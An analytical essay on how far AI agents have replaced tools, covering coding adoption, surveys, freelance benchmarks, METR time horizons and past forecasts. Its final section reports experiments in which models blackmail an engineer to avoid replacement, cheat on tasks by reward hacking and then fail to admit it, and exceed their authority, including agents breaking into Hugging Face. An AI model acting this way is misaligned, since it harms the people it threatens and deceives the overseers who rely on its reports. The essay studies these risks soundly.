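For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had 310. People reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89, but the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99. Many of the human reviews were thin, since people approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

As Branwen expected, the company replaced some of its human review with a quicker AI reviewer. It was under unusually strong pressure to do this because it had unlimited AI budgets and a public target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review also became the constraint inside Anthropic, which compared this to Amdahl's law.

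The change didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change went down slightly. But programmers only reverse a change after somebody notices it is bad. He and colleagues had no records of how hard the new code was to maintain or of later failures, such as faults that take two years to appear.

### More code, but how much more software?

After code passes review, someone still has to turn it into a product that people want. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding activity that Demirer and colleagues measured led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

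They explain the gap by how poorly AI effort substitutes for human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when one input is useless without more of the other and grows as the inputs become easier to swap. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A textbook formula shows what that means. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* matter equally at the start, output is

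Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If *A* is multiplied by 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this illustration, but the 24% figure is not far from the 30% increase in releases.

If that estimate holds, companies have a strong reason to use less human effort per release, which is again the pressure Branwen described. The estimate would also mean that agents had so far produced much less useful software than the amount of code suggests. The flat app usage is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may just take users from an older one. Programs that companies write for their own staff also wouldn't appear in an app store.

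### What the laboratories report about themselves

The highest figures for AI's share of the work come from the companies that make the models. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. Claude also wrote nearly all of Bun's Rust code, but Sumner chose the project and the method.

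In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This comes closer to measuring who is in charge, though people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 80% and 26% figures measure different things, so we can't use the gap between them to work out how many of Claude's lines a person directed.

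In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

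Outsiders have little to compare these claims with. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Independent figures exist for ordinary programming, but they measure something different. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that programmers in the United States wrote about a third of new functions with AI support at the end of 2024. This estimate comes from Python code on GitHub, and "support" could mean anything from one suggestion to a whole function.

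More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed a person to intervene, according to the same OpenAI announcement, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also covers. This may be the most informative of the companies' figures, and it makes agents look less independent. If agents succeeded at 80 out of 100 such tasks, fewer than 40 of those successes would have happened without help, so a researcher who left all 100 running overnight should expect to find most of them unfinished or wrong in the morning.

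## What businesses and users bought: chat or agents

Branwen forecast that customers would prefer agents to tools across the whole economy, not only in software, which suits agents unusually well. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or advice about AI. These companies benefit from high adoption figures, so their less flattering results deserve more weight.

### What companies told McKinsey

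The consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 2026 group had 595 respondents. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

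McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps on their own. The definition doesn't say whether a person must approve the steps, so an assistant that asks for approval before booking a taxi could count. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, but no more than about 12% of respondents were scaling them in any one business function.

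Companies can buy both chatbots and agents, but chatbots were still well ahead. Among respondents, 47% said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents and a similar share for coding agents. The growth at large companies is better evidence of what buyers prefer than this gap is, because chatbots had a head start of a couple of years.

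The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's profit to AI was 37%. It was 39% in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), and a two-point difference is within the range of chance. The flat figure is a good reason to doubt large claims about AI and profit, but it can't show whether agents are more profitable than chat, even though more companies were scaling agents. The question covered every kind of AI, including chatbots. Large organisations also supplied only about 36% of the respondents, so a 13-point rise in scaling agents among them adds less than five points to the share of all respondents whose organisations were doing so. Even if every one of those organisations had started to profit from AI for the first time, the total would have risen only to about 42%.

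Customers' spending would be better evidence than their survey answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025. But a company such as Anthropic sells the same models as a chat service, inside Claude Code, and by the token to other businesses, so its total revenue growth doesn't show which product customers wanted. The clearest figure tied to a single agent is still the twentyfold rise in spending on Claude Code at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but that company had told its programmers to double their output.

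### How much people hand over to Claude

In its Economic Index, a series of studies on how people use Claude, Anthropic divides conversations into automation and augmentation (Anthropic, 2026, June edition). In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input, either giving a single instruction such as "translate this document" or sending the result back for changes. In augmentation, the user and Claude work on the task together.

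This distinction differs from the one between tool and agent. Someone who has Claude translate a letter has automated the translation, but Claude has only produced text, and the person decides whether to send it.

In September 2025 Anthropic classed about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat service, as automation. The figure was 77% for businesses whose own software called the model directly. The split on Claude.ai has hardly moved since. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that augmentation made up 52% of conversations there in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) also found a slight rise in augmentation in direct business use. PPC Land describes the matching fall in automation as sharp, but attributes it to a change in how workflows were classified.

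A steady split on Claude.ai could hide a move towards agents, because people who want to delegate can use Claude Code instead. If users delegate 50 of every 100 tasks they bring to Claude.ai, and then move 20 of those 50 to Claude Code, augmentation's share of the remaining tasks rises from 50% to 62.5%, although nobody is collaborating more. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks done by agents, but it didn't publish each product's share of use.

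The June edition does compare the products by how much Claude decided for itself, rated on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, whereas the median session in Claude Code contained one human prompt.

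When Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the gap isn't fully explained by Claude Code sessions using Anthropic's most capable models much more often. This comparison is fairly close to keeping the model the same and changing only the product. But people chose their own product, and those who already liked to delegate probably chose Claude Code. Someone also has to publish the blog posts Claude Code writes, so these users gave up control over the steps but may have kept control of the outcome.

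### Whole jobs from a freelance marketplace

Buyers can only prefer agents for jobs that agents can finish. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how well agents complete work that clients had paid people to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 240 projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers left out physical work, jobs that require talking with the client, and jobs whose results take months to judge.

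An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three trained evaluators compare that work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. On 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site.

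The Center for AI Safety says the record doubles about every three months. That matches the two end points, but the latest jump depends on one model, and using the runner-up instead gives a doubling time of about four months. The agents also had more help than at the start. The original budget was $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July it was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and that each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work. A customer could buy the same help, so the scores fairly measure what agents can now deliver, but they exaggerate how much the models alone improved.

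A success rate of 41% can be just enough to change what a client does. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200, an agent's attempt costs $50, and checking the result takes $30 worth of the client's time. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost is

$80 + (1 − *p*) × $200

where *p* is the agent's chance of success. At 15.8% this comes to about $248, so the client should go straight to the freelancer. At 41.3% it comes to about $197, and trying the agent first saves $3. Clients who know what agents are good at can save much more. Scale Labs found the early successes mostly in sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval.

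This calculation assumes that the client recognises bad work, which can be hard. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, tuned it to match human verdicts on older agents, and then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. A company that replaced its human reviewers with this faster judge, as Branwen expected companies to do, would have accepted a lot of bad work.

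Even a perfect score would leave much of most jobs untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas an employee often has to find out what needs doing. In November 2026 their Epoch AI colleague Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

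### Small jobs disappeared before agents could do them

Demand for small freelance work fell while the agents in this test were still failing nearly every task. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. New postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing, 20% in translation and 27% in IT and networking. Early in 2026, Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less.

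AI agents are unlikely to have caused much of that fall, since even the best agent could complete only one in 40 Remote Labor Index projects in late 2025. Huxiu attributes the fall to clients now using ChatGPT to do small jobs themselves. If so, these clients stopped delegating to a person and began using a tool, which is the opposite of a move towards agents. Other causes, such as a weak economy, may have contributed, and the article doesn't separate them.

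The freelancers who remain often work on AI output. In a survey from autumn 2026, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that clients had asked 36.6% of digital freelancers to fix or finish AI-made work and 28.7% to lower their rates because AI could do the job more cheaply. Yet 45% had more work than a year earlier, and only 15% had less. The survey probably missed people who had left freelancing for lack of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports larger budgets and longer hours for AI-related projects, though both companies profit from that kind of work.

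### Customers, rivals or investors?

Companies might build agents because customers want them, because rival laboratories are building them, or because investors expect them. Branwen's argument relies on the first two. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to slow agents down, because an agreement among laboratories would remove much of the pressure if rivalry is the cause, but would leave customers looking for another seller if demand is. The three explanations make different predictions about what would happen if circumstances changed:

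| Main reason for building agents | Customers have to pay the full cost | Rivals stop building agents | Investors lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand from users | Most customers keep buying | Makers continue and gain customers | Makers continue, using revenue |
| Competition among laboratories | Makers continue even if sales fall | Makers slow down | Makers slow down only if rivals do |
| Investors' expectations | Sales fall, but makers continue while funding lasts | Makers continue | Makers cut back even where customers are satisfied |

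McKinsey's survey offers some good evidence of demand for coding agents. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. A change in what companies buy is more convincing evidence than a report that they are experimenting. The 6% of respondents who credited AI with the largest benefits were also about three times as likely as the rest to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents, so they apparently wanted more than they could afford. The survey has no equally good evidence of demand for agents in work other than software.

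Rivalry has probably affected the timing. OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic's first computer-use agent, although neither company had solved prompt injection. Prices have also fallen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the new models at lower prices than the previous ones. But companies also hurry and cut prices when they compete for customers who want the product, so neither fact is evidence of rivalry rather than demand.

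The case that investors drove the shift to agents rests on how much money went into AI. Stanford HAI reports that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 and went to a small number of companies and deals, so a few investors' beliefs could have a large effect. Those beliefs could easily be too optimistic. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The investment figures also cover AI in general and don't show that investors asked for agents. Customer demand seems the best-supported explanation for coding agents. For other agents, nobody has published the figures that would help most, such as how many customers renew after a discount ends.

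### Why people still buy advice

Some people keep using tools because they would be responsible for an agent's mistakes. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, the share of Claude conversations about tax was about eight times that of an average day in May. The taxpayer signs the return and is responsible for its contents, however good the advice. An agent that filed the return unasked would save an hour but leave the taxpayer liable for figures they had never seen. The agent's maker could promise to pay any penalties, but would then need to charge enough to cover them.

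Even when the law is clear, the risk of costly errors is a reason to keep a person involved. The companies that reported the largest benefits to McKinsey were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to have defined when a person must check the output. This group had only 92 respondents, who judged their own success, but the result suggests that companies can use more agents and still require human approval where it matters.

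Often a user's request involves no action for an agent to carry out. In Anthropic's June data, explanations were the most common product of conversations in chat and Cowork, at 17%. In personal conversations, explanations made up 25% and recommendations 22%. Someone who wants to understand a medical term needs only an explanation, though an agent might search more widely before giving it.

Other people want to make the decision themselves. Anthropic also surveyed its users, and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to how they used Claude. About 30% of these users worked in computing and mathematics, so they don't represent the public. When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half described working with AI on things that felt meaningful, or having a career that still mattered. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of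 their jobs. Since both groups were more than half, at least some users must have wanted both. Such a person might let an agent handle all their expense claims but still plan their own holidays because they enjoy choosing where to go. More reliable agents would win over customers who use tools only to avoid mistakes, but would do little to persuade this person to hand over the holiday planning.

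## Did agents arrive sooner or later than forecast?

Neither Karnofsky's 2012 essay nor Branwen's 2016 essay gave dates, so we can't say whether agents arrived sooner or later than either forecast, but we can check what the essays implied about order and speed. Both treated tools as the starting point. Karnofsky expected a long wait before agents, because people would not let software act until they were very sure it was safe. Branwen expected competition to shorten the wait, though he allowed that people might keep using tools while agents were considerably worse.

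The forecast was right that tools would come before agents, at least for products that many people used. Whether agents arrived sooner or later than forecast depends on what we count as their arrival.

### Four months, 27 months or 38 months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AutoGPT appeared four months later, far sooner than we would expect from Karnofsky's account, but it rarely finished anything difficult. It took about 27 months from ChatGPT's release to get a coding agent that professionals went on to use regularly, if we count to Anthropic's preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

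Models able to do work that would take a skilled person many hours came later still. METR (formerly ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. By its estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass eight hours, in February 2026, 38 months after ChatGPT's release.

The intervals also depend on the starting point. Counting from the release of GPT-3, which was already a fairly general tool in 2020, adds more than two years to each. But SayCan was directing a kitchen robot months before ChatGPT's release, so researchers had agents before the public had the best-known tool.

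The 27-month interval is probably the fairest test of the two essays, because it ends with people relying on an agent for their work. Anyone could download AutoGPT's code for nearly all of that time, so the wait was mostly for better models. Anthropic and OpenAI released their computer-use agents with prompt injection unsolved, so the wait wasn't for proof of safety. This fits Branwen's account better than Karnofsky's. But programmers can usually undo a bad change, so coding is also where someone as cautious as Karnofsky would have needed the least evidence of safety.

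### Forecasts that named a year

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) made the most successful dated forecast, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells a story year by year, and in 2022 people dream of an assistant that will obey "Buy me a USB stick" by comparing prices and making the purchase. In 2023 most such products don't work. In 2024 the models still "aren't really that agentic", because the notes they write to themselves degenerate into gibberish. In 2025 developers use reinforcement learning to train them to act, and in 2026 "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned".

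Kokotajlo's forecast was very close to what happened, including AutoGPT's failures. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research. He also expected much more AI propaganda than he could find evidence of, and he thought companies would build chip factories faster than they did.

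Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions. Scott Alexander, who wrote it, had by then worked with Kokotajlo on another forecast, so he isn't an independent judge. People also remember Kokotajlo's earlier forecast because it was largely accurate. Its success is good evidence about his judgement, but it doesn't show that forecasters in general predicted agents.

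Seth Herd's forecast was much too early. In April 2023, excited by AutoGPT, he wrote in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that the internet would be full of bots "doing stuff within a year". A year later, the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a few minutes. In *Have agentized LLMs changed the alignment landscape?*, Herd attributed the delay partly to developers putting more effort into better models than into better agents. The work on models still helped, since agents turned out to need better models.

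Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". His forecast was about right for programming but too early for other work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. That October, even the best agent failed nearly every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index. Altman's forecast is hard to refute because he wrote only that this "may" happen, whereas Kokotajlo had committed himself to a year.

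### How METR measures a time horizon

Arguments about dates need a scale on which agents can be early or late, and the one people use most is METR's. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in the paper that accompanied METR's March 2025 post. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure:

1. **Time people.** Professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours.
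2. **Run the agent.** The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the time *t* that a person needs. We can write it as P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. **Find the 50% point.** When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

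The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, so the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
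|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

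The values with intervals come from METR (2026), which published them in January with a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had raised the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, and the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high too.

METR's original paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, so on that trend models would have reached 12 hours in about March 2027. Opus 4.6 got there 13 months early. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

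That figure is uncertain because it depends on the choice of tasks. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

The same proportional rise in time horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of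 the fast growth in 2024 may reflect this easy stretch, but it can't be the whole explanation for fast growth, because the twelvefold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 happened entirely above that range.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Few employers would be satisfied with work that fails half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, and comparing it with the 50% horizon shows how agents fail.

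Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. The 50% horizon is ln 2/λ, or 0.693/λ, and the 80% horizon is ln 1.25/λ, or 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon is therefore 32% of the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 289 minutes, meaning that the model was expected to complete half of the tasks that take people that long. If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 9% of the 50% horizon. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 110 minutes to 21 hours, but with a constant failure rate even 110 minutes would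 imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

So success falls off much more slowly with length than a constant failure rate predicts. The two measurements imply a β of about 0.58 in METR's curve:

| Length of task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | 84% | 69% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours | 6% | 31% |

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit the model. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

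Cutting a job into shorter pieces therefore helps less than we would expect, because some pieces will be of a kind the agent can't do. Retrying also helps less. If an agent has an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, a second attempt raises its success rate to 75%. If it always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and has a 50% chance on the rest, a second attempt raises the rate only from 50% to 58%. An owner gains more by learning which tasks the agent is good at.

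When agents arrived also depends on which horizon is used. In METR's original estimates, the 50% horizon roughly doubled between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, from 138 to 289 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. Progress that autumn was therefore rapid for people who could easily discard failed attempts, but almost nonexistent for those who needed dependable work.

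### Was *AI 2027* too fast?

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which agents take over AI research and make it much faster. Its mid-2025 entry, "Stumbling Agents", described advertisements for personal assistants that could use a computer. That was accurate, since OpenAI had already released such an assistant, Operator.

At first, progress was slower than the scenario forecast. In August 2025, LessWrong user tdko (2025) compared the forecast with GPT-5's results. One of the scenario's curves reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and tdko correctly doubted that any model released that year would come close. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, so nine months of forecast progress took roughly a year.

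This is close to the authors' own grading. They estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, and later raised the estimate to nearly 75%. A development they expected in a year would take about 18 months at 65% of the forecast pace, and 16 months at 75%.

The scenario also expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The record was still below 85% in February 2026. But the flawed problems in the test probably made 85% impossible to reach fairly, so the miss is weaker evidence of slow progress than it seems.

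By November 2026, people were describing the AI 2027 scenario both as too slow and as far too fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called this "several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline". Kokotajlo now expected the rapid feedback loop in his scenario to happen "in 2027 after all". However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how well it supports METR's conclusion.

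The technology writer Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research to reach nearly the opposite view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that the longest real research tasks that Google's agents complete 80% of the time would take a person about nine minutes. His estimate for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated this task length by a factor of more than 100, and that extrapolating METR's results overestimates it by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

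Much of the smaller gap may come from which people METR timed. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field could be as much as ten times faster than they were. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a three- or fourfold difference, at most two doublings, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent rate. But ten is the top of the range, and Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

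OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the success rate of OpenAI's agents at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. As with Opus 4.5, success depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so these figures don't measure the models alone.

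### Scores that depend on cheating or judgement

Agents sometimes get a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to find these runs and re-score them. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended so heavily on how METR scored the cheating that it did not consider its figures robust.

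The way we count cheating can change a model's measured 50% horizon, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks of about the same length, but cheats on 25 of those 60. If we count every pass, it succeeds 60% of the time, and its horizon is longer than these tasks. If we count cheating as failure, it succeeds 35% of the time, and its horizon is shorter than these tasks. If we leave out the 25 tasks where it cheated, it succeeds on 35 of 75, or 47%. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, but it is the right choice for a customer who wants the work done.

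METR had warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It released harder tasks in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had measured the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

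METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and they did much worse. It had them design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes its tests, but rewarding one for choosing a good research question is much harder, because it may take years to learn whether the question was good.

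This is the best support so far for Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that people should expect a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He meant agents that an employer would hire in place of a person and that would keep learning on the job. His decade ends in 2035, so it is too soon to judge his forecast. Agents have improved at checkable work faster than his phrase suggests, but an agent whose ideas for new tests were all useless probably could not replace a person who designs them.

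## Experiments on whether agents deceive, cheat or exceed their orders

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to measure. It is also relevant to whether agents bring the dangers people predicted in 2012, when they warned that an AI might deceive people, pursue instrumental goals such as staying switched on, or follow its target so literally that it caused damage. Researchers can test for each by putting an agent in a situation where it would gain by misbehaving and counting how often it does. Most objections to these tests concern the situation the researchers set up.

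### Blackmail in a staged mailbox

The best-known test of instrumental goals is Anthropic's, from June 2025. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair (quoted in Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models, including other companies'. The highest blackmail rate in the study was 96% (Nolan 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

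The 96% blackmail rate applies to a situation in which blackmail was unusually useful, because the researchers had put the threat and a way to counter it in the same mailbox. To estimate the danger in ordinary use, we would have to multiply that rate by the chance that an agent meets such a situation. If one office agent in 100,000 ever did, there would be about ten cases of blackmail per million agents.

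A mailbox with exactly these two secrets in it also reads like the start of a thriller, so the models may have been continuing the plot, as Sydney may have been when it pleaded not to be shut down. Even if they were, the threat would do just as much harm to an engineer who received it.

Blackmail requires less agency than it seems to, because a threat is only text. A chat model that had read the same emails could threaten the engineer if he were using it. A model that controls an email account can also find the secret on its own and write to people who never chose to talk to it.

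### Why impossible tasks encourage cheating

For a coding agent, reward hacking might mean making its tests pass by changing the tests. The update rule that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero shows why hard tasks could encourage this. If a share *p* of the attempts in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing, each rewarded attempt scores

*A* = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

When 12 of 16 attempts succeed honestly, each success scores 0.58. When the task is impossible and one of the 16 gets the reward by cheating, that attempt scores 3.87. Training strengthens the cheating almost seven times as much as it strengthens each honest success, unless the program that checks the answers detects it.

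The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published cheating rates in July 2026. AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat in at least some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

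The definition covers both breaking a written rule and overstepping a limit nobody stated, though the second is more excusable. The rates may well be higher than they would be for office work, because security tests ask a model to find ways in that the defenders overlooked.

When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit that they had cheated, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They may have been mistaken about their own conduct rather than lying. But Karnofsky's proposal depends on people reading reports, and an owner who reads only the report will miss any cheating it leaves out, whether the model lied or was mistaken.

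Training can apparently reduce this behaviour a great deal. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI found that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol went beyond the permitted target in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 0%.

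Astra scored zero, but its true failure rate could be higher. If OpenAI had run 100 cases, for instance, a model that failed 3% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of passing them all. OpenAI also wrote the test after seeing how its earlier agents had failed, so Astra's result may not extend to other kinds of temptation.

### AISI's 122 runs with access to the internet

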